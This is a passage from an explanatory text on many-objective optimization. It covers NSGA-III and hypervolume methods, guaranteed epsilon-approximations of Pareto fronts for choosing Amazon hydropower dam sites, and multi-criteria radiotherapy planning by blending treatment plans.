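NSGA-III combines two coarse layers of directions. For ten objectives, an outer layer with three divisions has 220 directions and an inner layer with two divisions has 55, for a total of 275. The algorithm moves the inner directions towards the centre so that each includes some shortfall on every objective. *Many-Objective Problems Are Not Always Difficult for Pareto Dominance-Based Evolutionary Algorithms* (Ishibuchi, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2020) used this method for eight and ten objectives.

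| Objectives | Directions with 12 divisions | Directions in the 2020 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91 | 105 |
| 5 | 1,820 | 210 |
| 8 | 50,388 | 156 |
| 10 | 293,930 | 275 |

NSGA-III avoids the exponential running time that Zheng and Doerr proved for NSGA-II, but its guarantees require a very dense set of directions. According to *Runtime Analyses of NSGA-III on Many-Objective Problems* (2025), the first such proof, in *A Mathematical Runtime Analysis of the Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm III (NSGA-III)* (2022), needed at least 21n divisions for three-objective OneMinMax. For n = 40, that means 840 divisions, which give 354,061 directions for a front of 441 points. Later work reduced the required divisions by more than half, but even 420 divisions would give 88,831 directions.

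The 2025 paper proves that adding randomness to the choice of survivors can make NSGA-III exponentially faster. *On the Impact of Crossover in Many-Objective Optimization* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to versions of NSGA-III that combine two parent solutions. Theorists still understand these algorithms much better with two objectives than with more. None of this theory shows how well 275 directions represent a ten-objective front in practice.

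### When the directions don't fit the front

The outermost directions in NSGA-III have a shortfall on a single objective, so they point at options that are the best available on every other objective. Some fronts contain such options, and with three objectives these fronts look like a triangle with the same orientation as the set of directions. Other fronts are upside down, and their corners are options that are best on one objective and worst on all the others. Many of the directions then point at places where the front has no options, leaving few directions for much of the front.

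Most comparisons of these programs have used fronts that fit the directions. In the 2020 experiments, Ishibuchi and colleagues built 18 types of test problem with different fronts and sets of attainable scores. They compared NSGA-II with MOEA/D, NSGA-III and two related methods, running each program 51 times on each problem. With both eight and ten objectives, NSGA-II had the largest hypervolume on nine of the 18 types, seven of which had upside-down fronts. It failed completely, with a hypervolume of zero, on three other types, which included some of the most widely used tests.

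In the three failures, an option could be almost perfect on nine objectives and extremely bad on the tenth. To dominate such an option, another has to match all nine near-perfect scores, which hardly ever happens, so NSGA-II kept such options for many generations. On one of the three types, random search got closer to the front than NSGA-II did. Changing the problem slightly to rule out these options improved NSGA-II's results considerably. Ishibuchi and colleagues consider it unrealistic that nine of ten objectives could be optimized at once, so they think these tests make NSGA-II look worse than it is.

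However, the tests on which NSGA-II did well are also artificial. In all 18 types, some decisions improve or worsen every objective at once, so changing one of them always produces an option that dominates the old one or is dominated by it. With ten unrelated objectives, a random change does so only once in 512 tries on average. NSGA-II's number of wins with ten objectives also fell to between five and eight when Ishibuchi and colleagues used other measures of quality. Its options were further from the front than any other program's on 16 of the 18 types, but it still won some comparisons because its options were more widely spread.

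### When extra objectives do no harm

Suppose a tenant cares only about living close to four places, such as work, a school, a station and a park. If these places are the corners of a square on the map, every location inside the square is on the front, because moving closer to one place means moving away from another. With eight places at the corners of an octagon, the front is the inside of the octagon. The front is still two-dimensional even though the number of objectives has doubled, so 200 locations can cover it well. Ishibuchi and colleagues reported in 2011 that NSGA-II achieved this coverage with both four and eight places.

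Oliver Schütze, Adriana Lara and Carlos Coello Coello made the general argument that an added objective need not make a problem harder if it doesn't add a dimension to the front. They supported it with experiments on similar distance problems with more than two decision variables.

The 2011 packing experiments support this too. Ishibuchi and colleagues started with two objectives and added up to eight more, each a mix of 90% original objective and 10% new random objective. NSGA-II approached the front about as fast with ten of these objectives as with two. MOEA/D became somewhat slower, probably because its weight vectors covered all ten dimensions although the front extended mainly in two. With six objectives, MOEA/D led NSGA-II in hypervolume by 7%, compared with 21% when the objectives were unrelated.

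In a further test, the eight added objectives were different mixtures of the original two. NSGA-II's hypervolume, measured on the original two objectives, was 2% larger than when it searched with those two alone. The extra objectives had made its options more varied. Removing one of two nearly duplicate objectives may therefore do little to speed up the search, although a shorter list of objectives is still easier for the overseer to read.

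### Searching by hypervolume

Hypervolume can also guide a search directly. The program SMS-EMOA sorts options into layers, then removes the option whose loss reduces the hypervolume least. It needs no reference directions, so users don't have to fit them to the shape of the front. Ishibuchi and colleagues noted good results with this approach in their 2008 review.

The main obstacle to using hypervolume is computing time. According to Zheng and colleagues, the fastest known exact method for calculating it takes time proportional to S^(m/3) for S options and m objectives, apart from logarithmic factors. If the number of options grows tenfold, the time grows about tenfold with three objectives but more than 2,000-fold with ten. The time to compute crowding distance grows only slightly faster than the number of options, regardless of the number of objectives. Measuring the hypervolume of a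 final set of 275 options is feasible even with ten objectives, as Ishibuchi and colleagues showed in 2020. But a search guided by hypervolume has to repeat the calculation in every generation, so programs for many objectives often estimate the hypervolume, use a measure that is faster to compute, or search for only a few options.

### What the overseer gets with ten objectives

When ten objectives all conflict, the front is normally a nine-dimensional surface. The methods in this section typically return a few hundred points on or near it (275 in the 2020 experiments). Even a grid with two points along each dimension would need 2⁹ = 512 points, and one with three would need 3⁹ = 19,683. If an overseer likes one of the 275 options but wants slightly more of one objective, the set may contain no similar option to switch to.

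The set is also hard to read, since 275 options with ten scores each make a table of 2,750 numbers. Purshouse and Fleming pointed out that even if a program could find enough options to represent the whole surface in detail, that much information might overwhelm the person choosing among them.

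## Choosing dam sites in the Amazon with six objectives

The evolutionary programs in the previous section return a few hundred options, usually with no guarantee about the ones they have missed. An algorithm can give a guarantee for some problems, including choosing sites for hydropower dams in the Amazon basin.

Flecker, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing adverse impacts of Amazon hydropower expansion*, counted 158 dams that were operating or under construction in the basin and another 351 proposed ones. Each of the 509 can be in or out, so there are 2⁵⁰⁹ possible sets of dams, or about 10¹⁵³. Flecker and colleagues call each set a portfolio and score it on six objectives:

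- *Energy*: the total generating capacity of the dams.
- *River connectivity*: how much of the river network remains joined up for migrating fish and for boats.
- *Sediment transport*: how much of the sediment that builds and fertilizes the floodplains still travels downstream.
- *Degree of regulation*: how much of the rivers' annual flow the reservoirs hold back. Lower is better.
- *Fish diversity threat*: how far the dams endanger areas rich in fish species, especially species found nowhere else. Lower is better.
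- *Greenhouse gas emissions*: the gases that the reservoirs give off. Lower is better, and some reservoirs emit as much as fossil fuels would for the same energy.

Energy conflicts with the five environmental objectives, since the rivers do best with no dams. The environmental objectives also conflict with each other, because the best sites differ from one objective to the next.

### A smaller set with a guarantee

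A set of options approximates the front *within epsilon* (ε) if, for every option on the front, the set contains one that scores at least 1 − ε times as much on each objective. With ε = 0.05, whichever portfolio on the front a planner would have picked, the set contains one that scores at most 5% lower on each objective. For objectives where lower is better, the tolerance limits how much higher the score can be.

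Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2000), in *On the Approximability of Trade-offs and Optimal Access of Web Sources*, gave a short argument that a fairly small set of this kind always exists. They divided the scale for each objective into intervals whose upper end is 1 + ε times their lower end. With ε = 0.05, the first interval might run from 1 to 1.05 and the next from 1.05 to 1.1025. Together the intervals cut the space of scores into boxes. The set contains one option from the front for each box that has any. Any other option in the same box scores at most 5% more on any objective, so the one in the set can stand in for it.

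One objective doesn't need to be divided into intervals. Gomes-Selman, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *Boosting Efficiency for Computing the Pareto Frontier on Tree Structured Networks*, draw the boxes on all objectives but one, and in each box they keep the option that is best on the remaining objective. Suppose the best score on each objective is 100 times the worst. With a tolerance of 5%, each divided objective needs ln 100 / ln 1.05 intervals, or about 94. With three objectives, two are divided, so the set has at most about 9,000 options. With six objectives, five are divided, and the limit is about 7.5 billion. Even with a tolerance of 25%, the limit is about 3.7 million.

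These are upper limits, and the smallest adequate set can be far smaller. If one option were nearly the best on every objective, it could represent the whole front. According to Herzel, Bazgan and colleagues (2019), in *One-Exact Approximate Pareto Sets*, a fast method can find the smallest set for two objectives if all the options are listed. For three or more objectives, the problem is NP-hard even with the full list, so no known method is fast in every case.

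The guarantee also covers only the scores. A stand-in with nearly the same scores may have its dams on different rivers, which would matter to the people who live beside them. The scores themselves can also differ by up to the tolerance, and 5% of 80 gigawatts is 4 gigawatts, or four dams of 1,000 megawatts each.

### Working down the river

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved that an algorithm can build such a small set in polynomial time exactly when it can also solve a simpler problem in polynomial time. In the simpler problem, the algorithm is given a target for each objective and must either find an option that meets every target or establish that no option beats them all by a factor of 1 + ε.

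Wu, Gomes-Selman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficiently Approximating the Pareto Frontier*, built the set for the Amazon with *dynamic programming*, which solves small parts of a problem first and combines the results. Their method relies on the shape of a river network, in which tributaries join on the way to the sea but don't split. It has four steps:

1. Cut the network at every dam site. Each connected stretch of river between sites becomes one unit. In the 2018 data, this reduced about four million river segments to 468 stretches separated by 467 dam sites.
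2. Start with the stretches furthest upstream and work towards the sea.
3. Where two branches meet, combine every surviving plan for one branch with every surviving plan for the other, and with the four ways of building or not building the dams at the ends of the two branches.
4. Discard the combinations that are dominated, then move downstream and repeat.

For example, suppose dams Q and R stand on two tributaries that meet above a third dam, P. There are 100 km of river below P, 60 km between P and the other two sites, 40 km above Q and 50 km above R. Q would supply 3 units of energy, R 2 and P 6. Connectivity is the length of river that a fish can reach from the sea. The program first looks only at the part above P:

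| Dams built above P | Energy | River still connected above P | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 150 km | Yes |
| Q | 3 | 110 km | Yes |
| R | 2 | 100 km | No, Q alone is better on both |
| Q and R | 5 | 60 km | Yes |

It then combines the three remaining upstream plans with building or not building P, which makes six plans instead of eight. If P is built, fish can reach only the lowest 100 km, whichever dams are built upstream. Of the three plans that include P, the one with all three dams supplies the most energy, 11 units, so it dominates the other two. Four plans remain on the front.

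Discarding R alone early is safe because a dam further downstream either leaves the upstream score unchanged or reduces it by a fixed share, and neither can reverse the ranking of two upstream plans.

The number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of branches that meet at one point. In the model of the whole Amazon, 44 branches join at the mouth, and there are about 18 trillion ways of building or not building just the 44 dams nearest to it. Wu and colleagues added artificial junctions so that branches join two at a time and the program can discard dominated plans after each step. In a test on the western Amazon, this cut the time for an exact calculation from more than a day to under three seconds.

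They also ran NSGA-II. It came about as close to the exact front as their own method did with a 10% tolerance, but it took longer and gave no guarantee.

### Rounding the scores

The lists of surviving plans can still grow exponentially. Gomes-Selman and colleagues found that with four objectives and a tolerance of 1%, the program would have to consider about 145 billion combinations at a single junction.

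Wu and colleagues shorten the lists by rounding. At each junction, the program rounds each objective's score from upstream down to a multiple of a small step, which is ε times the local stretch of river's contribution to that objective. When several plans have the same rounded scores, the program needs to keep only one. Rounding loses at most a fraction ε of each stretch's contribution. A plan's total score is the sum of these contributions, so it also falls by at most a fraction ε. Energy comes from dams rather than stretches of river, so it needs a slightly different rule, with the same guarantee.

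To prove that the result approximates the front, suppose the program discards a plan X that belongs on the front. Then it has kept some plan Y whose rounded scores are at least as high as X's.

- Y's true scores are at least as high as Y's rounded scores.
- Y's rounded scores are at least as high as X's rounded scores.
- X's rounded scores are at least 1 − ε times X's true scores.

So Y scores at least 1 − ε times as much as X on every objective and can stand in for it.

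The proven limit on the running time is proportional to (n/ε)^(2m) for n stretches, m objectives and a tolerance of ε. Halving the tolerance multiplies this limit by 64 with three objectives and by 4,096 with six.

Gomes-Selman and colleagues made the method up to a thousand times faster, mainly by finding dominated plans more efficiently. They could then compute exact fronts for the Marañón, a river basin in Peru with just over 100 dam sites. Their objectives were energy, sediment, connectivity and earthquake risk at the sites.

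| Objectives | Plans on the exact front | Plans returned with ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, sediment | 25,732 | 318 |
| The same and connectivity | 283,898 | 5,563 |
| The same and earthquake risk | 23,364,120 | 1,479,660 |

A tolerance of 0.1% removes 99% of the plans when there are two objectives but only 94% when there are four. At a looser tolerance of 10%, the program returned 1,406 plans for the four objectives in 28 seconds, whereas computing the exact front took almost nine days.

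For the whole Amazon with the same four objectives, it returned 2,193,314 plans in about five days at a tolerance of 5%, and 23,019 plans in about seven minutes at 25%. Most of those 23,019 are not needed for the guarantee. Gomes-Selman and colleagues also tried a second method, which uses a general-purpose solver to find the best plan in each box, and it returned only 95 plans at 25%. A planner could read 95 plans, although a loss of up to a quarter on every objective is a lot to accept.

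### Six objectives from runs with fewer

Bai, Shi and colleagues (2023) report in *Efficiently Approximating High-Dimensional Pareto Frontiers for Tree-Structured Networks Using Expansion and Compression* that the guaranteed method works well with three or four objectives, but its performance drops sharply at five. They ran it as a baseline on all six of Flecker and colleagues' objectives, and it took more than ten days in every basin they tried. They could set ε to 0.1 in the Marañón, but had to set it to 1 in two larger basins and to 1.25 for the whole Amazon. An ε of 1 or more guarantees nothing useful, because even at 1 a stand-in only has to score at least zero.

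Bai and colleagues proposed two ways to reach the six-objective front through smaller problems:

- *Expansion* runs the method on energy and two of the five environmental objectives, and repeats this for all ten possible pairs. It then scores every resulting portfolio on all six objectives, pools them and removes the dominated ones. A second version uses energy and three environmental objectives at a time.
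- *Compression* merges pairs of environmental objectives into weighted sums. A run with three scores can then cover four or five objectives. Energy always keeps its own score, because without it the best portfolio would be to build nothing.

The runs are independent, so they can be split across many computers. Each run had to finish within 80 hours. Neither method guarantees anything about the six-objective front. Bai and colleagues give an example in which runs with two objectives find only the edges of a three-objective front. They assume the objectives are related closely enough for the six-objective front to lie near a surface with fewer dimensions.

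To compare the methods, they divided the space of scores into boxes like Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's, pooled the portfolios from all the methods, and removed every box that another occupied box dominated. For each method, they then counted the remaining boxes that contained at least one of its portfolios. In the table, the number after "Expansion" or "Compression" is how many of the original objectives were used in that run.

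| Basin | Box size | All six at once | Expansion 3 | Expansion 4 | Compression 3 | Compression 4 | Compression 5 | Expansion and compression together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marañón | 1% | 12,070 | 9 | 2 | 1,344 | 14,884 | 1,620 | 17,425 |
| Marañón | 5% | 35 | 1 | 0 | 747 | 771 | 2 | 816 |
| Tapajós | 1% | 0 | 681 | 382 | 1,435 | 14,878 | 0 | 17,371 |
| Tapajós | 5% | 0 | 44 | 22 | 187 | 1,057 | 0 | 1,277 |
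| Western Amazon | 1% | 0 | 66 | 149 | 306 | 20,851 | 0 | 21,371 |
| Western Amazon | 5% | 0 | 6 | 11 | 27 | 1,160 | 0 | 1,191 |
| Whole Amazon | 1% | 0 | 6,778 | 9 | 1,623 | 1,243 | 2,397 | 12,044 |
| Whole Amazon | 5% | 0 | 485 | 1 | 216 | 85 | 75 | 847 |

In the Marañón, where the six-objective run had a meaningful tolerance, it did well with 1% boxes, holding 12,070 compared with 17,425 for expansion and compression together. In the other basins it held none, which is unsurprising when ε is 1 or more.

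Compression found most of the boxes in the three smaller areas. In the whole Amazon, expansion with three objectives found the most boxes, and expansion with four found almost none. The runs with four objectives had to round coarsely, with ε = 2, to finish in time, while those with three could use ε = 0.5. For a fixed amount of computing, ignoring one more objective worked better than rounding so coarsely.

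With 5% boxes, the two methods together occupy 847 boxes for the whole Amazon. One portfolio from each of these could stand in, within 5%, for every portfolio in the comparison. That is far below the limit of 7.5 billion in the earlier example, and it is tempting to conclude that the six-objective front is small after all. But the 847 boxes don't prove this:

- Bai and colleagues took at most 3,000 portfolios from each expansion or compression run before counting.
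- The runs may have missed whole regions of the front, and a box that no method reached can't be counted.
- The count depends on which methods are in the comparison. A new method could add boxes or remove some by dominating them, and Bai and colleagues warn against using the number as a general measure of quality.

If the front were a full five-dimensional surface, shrinking the boxes from 5% to 1% would multiply their number by almost 3,000. For the whole Amazon, the count rises only 14-fold, from 847 to 12,044. This fits the assumption that the front is close to a surface with fewer dimensions, but a sparse sample would produce a similar pattern because it would have too few portfolios to fill the new boxes.

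### Leaving objectives out

Expansion and compression are temporary forms of *objective reduction*, which means solving a problem with fewer objectives than it started with. *Are All Objectives Necessary?* (Brockhoff and Zitzler, 2006) is about whether some objectives can be dropped. An objective is strictly redundant if removing it leaves every dominance comparison unchanged, so that the front contains the same options with or without it.

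Few objectives in practice are redundant in that sense, so an analyst needs to know how much error removing one would introduce. One measure is the largest advantage on the missing objective that any newly dominated option had over the option that now dominates it. Take the five flats from the first section, scored on size, quiet and light. If the tenant drops light, B dominates D and C dominates E. D was 4 points brighter than B, and E was 4 points brighter than C, so the error is 4 points on a scale of 10. A tenant who wouldn't give up any size or quiet for 4 points of light can safely drop the objective. To calculate this error, the analyst needs a list of options scored on all the objectives, including the one that might be dropped.

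An approach that needs less computation is *principal component analysis*, which finds a few weighted combinations of the objectives that account for most of the variation in a sample of options. If two combinations account for nearly all the variation in six objectives, the analyst keeps the objectives with the largest weights in those two and drops the others. This works only if the sample resembles the options the overseer will choose between. It also treats variation as a sign of importance, but the overseer may care most about an objective that hardly varies in the sample, such as the risk of a rare disaster.

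In the Amazon, connectivity and sediment transport favour different dam sites, but an analyst might drop one of them because they would probably be correlated in a random sample of portfolios, since both get worse as more dams are built. Portfolios that are optimal for connectivity often include dams high in the Andes, which do little harm to connectivity because they are far from the river's mouth. Portfolios that are optimal for sediment rarely include these dams, because the Andes supply most of the river's nutrient-rich sediment. Flecker and colleagues found that an 80-gigawatt portfolio planned for connectivity would trap a far larger share of the basin's sediment than one planned for sediment.

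They suggest that planners could combine related services into bundles and optimize those. If a bundle is a weighted sum, optimizing it can miss options in dents of the front, and Bai and colleagues show that the exact front for energy and connectivity in the Tapajós basin has dents. Expansion is less risky for the overseer in one respect, because it scores the results on all six objectives even though each search leaves some out. The overseer can therefore see when a portfolio does badly on a neglected objective.

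### What the front showed about past dams

Flecker and colleagues used the front to compare the existing dams with the portfolios that planners could have chosen from the start, which did not require anyone to choose among them.

The Amazon basin got its first dam in 1914, and by 2012 its river network had lost less than 10% of its connectivity. Within a few years, three very large dams, Santo Antônio and Jirau on the Madeira River and Belo Monte on the Xingu, increased the network's fragmentation by nearly 40%. Other portfolios of dams could have provided the same capacity with little loss of connectivity. Coordinated planning could have produced up to four times as much hydropower without exceeding the present loss.

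This comparison considers one environmental objective at a time, so an ordinary curve can show it. It also gives the most favourable picture of what planning could have achieved, because a portfolio that is best for connectivity may be poor for sediment. On degree of regulation and the other objectives, the existing dams were much closer to the best possible.

### What it told planners about future dams

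With all six objectives, Flecker and colleagues' algorithm found about 30 optimal portfolios within half a gigawatt of an 80-gigawatt target. Listing five environmental scores for each makes a table of about 150 numbers, which a committee could read in one sitting. Fixing the energy target made the list this short. The algorithm approximates the Pareto front, so the exact front may well contain more portfolios at that level.

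The 30 portfolios differ vastly in their environmental results, and the calculation does not rank them. Flecker and colleagues say that society and decision-makers may give some objectives more weight than others. Gordon Holtgrieve, an ecologist who was not involved in the study, told the environmental news site Mongabay in 2022 that no configuration of dams was good on every environmental factor, so difficult decisions remain.

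Planners usually decide on dams one at a time, so they might prefer to know which individual dams are good choices. Flecker and colleagues counted how often each proposed dam appears in the optimal portfolios. When they considered energy and one environmental objective at a time, about 60% of the proposed dams appeared in every optimal portfolio for some objectives and in none for others. With all six objectives together, few dams appeared frequently. Similarly, in the artificial problems of Allmendinger and colleagues, the solutions on the front had less in common as objectives were added. Planners therefore get many good portfolios but only a short list of dams that are good choices under most priorities.

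How often a dam appears in the approximation's portfolios can depend on which portfolios the program kept, because each one may represent others that have similar scores but different dams. A high frequency also doesn't necessarily mean that a dam is a good choice, because portfolios that no planner would choose count as much as attractive ones.

The results also depend on the size of the region planners consider. When the objectives are energy and sediment, 70 of the 144 proposed dams in the Tapajós basin appear in at least half of the optimal portfolios for that basin alone. When planners consider the whole Amazon, 142 of them do. The Tapajós carries little sediment, so its dams look much better when compared with dams on the muddy rivers of the west. Among 114 proposed dams in the western Amazon, the number that appear in at least half of the optimal portfolios falls from 36 to 21 when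 planners consider the whole Amazon. A dam that looks harmless in a national plan can therefore be a poor choice for the Amazon as a whole, and vice versa.

Flecker and colleagues found that in every Amazonian country, planning dams nationally rather than across the basin gave the basin worse results on at least one environmental objective. Many proposed dams in Ecuador did better in a basin-wide plan than in a national one. But the objectives left out earthquake risk and the cost of sending electricity over long distances, which could make those dams much less attractive. Comparing plans by Pareto dominance would not reveal this, because it uses only the included objectives.

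### Showing six dimensions on a screen

Because people cannot picture a six-dimensional front, Flecker and colleagues built an interactive display called Amazon EcoVistas. One view they use is a *parallel coordinate plot*. It has a vertical axis for each objective, and each portfolio is a line that crosses every axis at its score. When two lines cross between neighbouring axes, they show a trade-off between the two objectives.

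With thousands of portfolios, the lines merge into a solid band. An earlier display by Gomes-Selman and colleagues lets planners set limits on each axis and hides every portfolio outside them. Planners can also click on a portfolio to see its dams on a map. In one example with four objectives and a tolerance of 40%, 1,440 portfolios remained within the limits, so planners would have to tighten the limits considerably to compare portfolios one by one.

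Flecker and colleagues recommend using the front mainly as a "first filter" to find especially harmful dams, then letting local interests guide the choice of sites. Carla Gomes, who co-led the work, told Mongabay that the model can't replace field work with traditional communities and can't yet account for many social, political and cultural factors.

Philip Fearnside of Brazil's National Institute of Amazonian Research disagreed with the starting point, telling Mongabay that Brazil should reject any Amazon dam above 10 megawatts and use its large potential for wind and solar power. The front can't resolve this dispute. It includes building no more dams, because no other option does as well on the environmental objectives, and the options did not include wind and solar farms.

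### Later work and use in decisions

Later studies changed the options, the limits or the number of objectives. *Scaling Up Pareto Optimization for Tree Structures with Affine Transformations* (Grimson, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) added the option of putting floating solar panels on the dams' reservoirs. This shifted the front towards more energy, so a given energy target could be met with less environmental harm. The paper also sped up the guaranteed method, by more than a factor of ten in some cases.

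Grimson, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Aware Pareto Optimization for Tree-Structured Networks*, studied the Magdalena basin in Colombia with upper and lower limits on energy, based on targets for net-zero emissions by 2050. They found that computing the whole front first and applying the limits afterwards can lose good options. Suppose the upper limit is 10 gigawatts. A portfolio with 12 gigawatts may dominate one with 9, so an ordinary program discards the smaller one. The limit then rules out the larger one, and the planner never sees the 9-gigawatt portfolio, which may have been among the best allowed. The program therefore has to account for an upper limit on an objective to be maximized before it starts discarding options, because sliders on a finished front can't restore discarded ones.

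In a short conference study of the Amazon, Puzzoli and colleagues (2025) considered only two objectives, energy and carbon emissions, and found that the groups of efficient and inefficient dams were both stable. They regard this as a sound starting point for discussion among decision-makers. Flecker and colleagues' results suggest that much of this stability would disappear if the other four objectives were added.

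There is little evidence that the front has influenced a decision about a dam. Neither Flecker and colleagues nor Mongabay reported that a government had used it to approve or reject a dam. The Amazon Cooperation Treaty Organization, a forum of Amazonian countries, hosts the 2022 study on its website, but Flecker and colleagues write in the study that countries have not yet made adequate use of the organization to plan hydropower together. A basin-wide portfolio needs someone with authority over the whole basin, but each country currently chooses its own dams.

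## Radiotherapy plans with up to ten objectives

Radiotherapy planners can average two treatment plans, which makes a front with many objectives much easier to represent. This isn't possible with dam portfolios, because a country either builds a dam or doesn't.

Radiotherapy kills tumour cells with beams of radiation, usually X-rays, which also damage the healthy tissue around the tumour. In *intensity-modulated* radiotherapy, the machine treats the patient from several angles and varies the strength of the radiation across each beam. As Craft (2013) describes in *Multi-criteria optimization methods in radiation therapy planning*, a program divides the beams into roughly 10,000 small *beamlets* and the patient's body into roughly a million small cubes. A plan is a list of beamlet strengths. The dose to each cube, measured in grays (Gy), is the sum of what all the beamlets deliver there.

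### More than ten organs near one tumour

The physician wants a high dose in every part of the tumour and a low dose in every organ nearby. These goals conflict because the radiation doesn't stop at the edge of the tumour. The goals for different organs also conflict, since a plan that spares the liver may give too much to the stomach. Each organ therefore has its own objective, usually to minimize its mean or highest dose.

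Head and neck tumours have especially many organs nearby, easily more than ten according to Craft. Too much radiation to the salivary glands causes a dry mouth, and too much to the throat muscles makes swallowing difficult. The checklist in Rolland, Favrel and colleagues (2023), *Dosimetric comparison of VMAT standard optimization (SO) and multi‐criteria optimization (MCO) treatment plans*, covers 16 healthy structures, including the spinal cord and the lenses of the eyes, and two target regions with different prescribed doses. Bokrantz and Forsgren (2011), *A dual algorithm for approximating Pareto sets in convex multi-criteria optimization*, say that planning problems of this kind commonly have up to about ten objectives. Some newer studies have used 15.

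In ordinary planning, a planner chooses weights for the objectives, runs the program, looks at the result and adjusts the weights. The physician then reviews the plan and may send it back. Craft calls this process inefficient and says it often leads to suboptimal plans. The alternative is to compute a set of plans on the Pareto front first and then let someone explore them.

### Blending two plans

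Suppose plans P and Q give the tumour the same dose. The two objectives are the highest dose anywhere in the spinal cord and the highest dose anywhere in a salivary gland. For simplicity, each organ has only two cubes. All doses are in grays.

| Plan | Cord, cube 1 | Cord, cube 2 | Highest in cord | Gland, cube 1 | Gland, cube 2 | Highest in gland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
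| Q | 20 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Half of each | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The plan in the last row sets every beamlet to the average of its strengths in P and Q. Because doses add up, every cube receives the average of its doses in the two plans. The highest dose in the cord is 25 Gy, which is below the average of the two plans' scores (40 and 20 Gy, averaging 30), because the cube with the highest dose in P is not the one with the highest dose in Q. The same happens in the gland.

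If f is an objective where lower is better, and a blend takes a share λ of plan x and the rest from plan y, the general rule is

f(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≤ λf(x) + (1 − λ)f(y)

Objectives that obey this rule, such as mean dose and highest dose, are called *convex*. The constraints must be convex too, which means that any blend of two permitted plans is also permitted. With both conditions met, every blend is a usable plan that scores at least as well on each objective as the same blend of the original scores. This guarantee doesn't hold for some other things that people average, such as the trained language models in a later section.

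Because plans can be blended, two plans can represent all the options on the line between them, and three can represent a triangle. If a front with ten objectives were flat and had one corner for each objective, ten plans would reproduce the whole front. More plans help only where the front curves. Without blending, even a coarse grid would need hundreds of plans.

### How many plans are enough

Craft and Thomas Bortfeld studied this question on real patients in *How many plans are needed in an IMRT multi-objective plan database?* (2008). Their conference abstract, *How many plans are required to represent Pareto surfaces in multi-objective IMRT planning?*, describes the method. They took cases of pancreatic, prostate and brain cancer with 3 to 10 objectives, added plans from the front one at a time, and measured each new plan's distance from the nearest blend of the earlier ones. After about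 40 plans, every new plan was very close to a blend of earlier ones.

The number of plans needed depends on how much error is acceptable. In *Projections onto the Pareto surface in multicriteria radiation therapy optimization*, Bokrantz and Miettinen (2015) summarize two studies of problems with five to ten objectives, one by Craft and Bortfeld and a later one by Bokrantz. Sets of fewer than about 20 plans had errors above 10%, and bringing the error below 5% took up to about 75 plans.

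In the worst case, the number of plans needed for a given error grows exponentially with the number of objectives, but Bokrantz and Miettinen note that studies of radiotherapy have found slower growth. Craft later found that the growth was at most linear for fronts of up to five dimensions.

The growth is slow partly because many of the objectives are correlated. A plan that protects the left eye usually protects the left optic nerve too. *Deliverable navigation for multicriteria step and shoot IMRT treatment planning* (Craft and Richter, 2012) cites an analysis of fronts with many objectives in which nearly all the variation lay along three or four dimensions. Ten objectives that all conflicted strongly would probably need many more plans.

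### Bounding the error from both sides

When new plans stop adding anything, the set may be complete, or the program may be searching in the wrong places. A *sandwich algorithm* can put a firm limit on the error by enclosing the front between two surfaces. Suppose P has the lowest gland dose of any possible plan and Q has the lowest cord dose. Each plan's scores are given as (cord, gland).

- The *inner approximation* consists of blends of the known scores. Here it is the straight line from P at (40, 20) to Q at (20, 40). Blending P and Q achieves these scores or better.
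- The *outer approximation* is a limit that no plan can pass. No plan can bring either organ below 20 Gy, so none can do better than (20, 20).

The true front lies between the two. The midpoint of the line, (30, 30), is 10 Gy worse than (20, 20) on both objectives. So for any plan on the front, some blend of P and Q is at most 10 Gy worse on each objective.

The algorithm computes its next plan where the gap is widest, by minimizing a weighted sum of the scores whose weights match the slope of the inner approximation there. In this example the weights are equal. Suppose the result is a plan R at (24, 24). No plan has scores that add up to less than R's 48, so the algorithm can cut the corner off the outer approximation. The inner approximation now runs from P to R to Q, which is closer to the front. This one extra plan reduces the largest possible error from 10 Gy to 2.4 Gy. The algorithm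 repeats this step until the error is small enough.

Weighted sums are enough here because the front of a convex problem has no dents. The difficulty is finding the widest gap, which takes exponentially longer as the number of objectives grows. Bokrantz and Forsgren knew of no earlier use of a sandwich algorithm with more than six objectives. Their algorithm reduced the computing effort by orders of magnitude, and the journal version of their work, *An Algorithm for Approximating Convex Pareto Surfaces Based on Dual Techniques*, describes it as practical for up to ten objectives.

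### Moving a slider

Once the computer has a set of plans, the physician or planner explores blends of them on a screen that shows a slider for each objective and the dose in each part of the body.

Suppose the current plan is the equal blend of P and Q, with 25 Gy in each organ, and the physician moves the cord slider to 24 Gy. The software reduces P's share from 50% to 40%. The cord now receives at most 24 Gy, but the highest dose in the gland rises to 28 Gy, and the gland's slider moves to show this. Lowering the cord dose by another 1 Gy would raise the gland dose by another 3 Gy. The physician can also lock a slider so that later moves can't make that objective worse than a chosen limit.

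Craft and Richter describe the calculation behind each move. The software keeps a table with one row of scores for each computed plan. It looks for nonnegative shares, adding up to 1, that make the chosen objective as low as possible while keeping the blended scores on the other objectives within their limits. This is a small linear program that doesn't involve the million cubes. Computers solve such problems very quickly, so the physician sees the trade-off immediately and never has to read a table of options.

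Rolland and colleagues report that RayStation, a commercial planning program, needs at least 2n plans for n objectives, and that their clinic uses 4n to get closer to the true Pareto front. In the version Craft and Richter used, each of the first n plans was optimized for a different objective. One more plan weighted all the objectives equally, and the rest targeted pairs of objectives that conflicted strongly.

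For ten objectives, the rule gives 20 to 40 plans. According to the figures in Bokrantz and Miettinen, the error reaches 10% at about 20 plans, so a physician who uses the minimum may choose a blend that is some distance from the front. To correct this, Bokrantz and Miettinen propose that after the physician chooses a blend, the program searches for a plan that is at least as good on every objective. They tested this on one prostate case and one head and neck case, each with three ways of delivering the radiation, and the mean dose to the organs fell by 3.1 Gy on average.

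However, they warn that a clinician could judge the corrected plan worse even if it is better on every objective, because the objectives don't capture everything that matters. They therefore tested a second version that also had to preserve how the dose was distributed within each organ and target, which gave an average reduction of 2.0 Gy.

### Computing every slider position

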